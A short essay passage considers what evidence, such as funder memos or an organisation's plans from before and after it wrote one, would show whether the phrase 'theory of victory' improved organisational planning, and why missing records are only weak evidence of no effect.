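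Outsiders cannot see most of the decisions that would show whether the phrase improved planning. Good evidence would be a memo in which a funder rejected a project because the applicant could not explain how the danger would end, or an organisation's plans from before and after it wrote a theory of victory. The people involved would also have to say what they would otherwise have done, which they might not remember accurately. The lack of such records is only weak evidence that the phrase had no effect, since organisations rarely publish internal plans.
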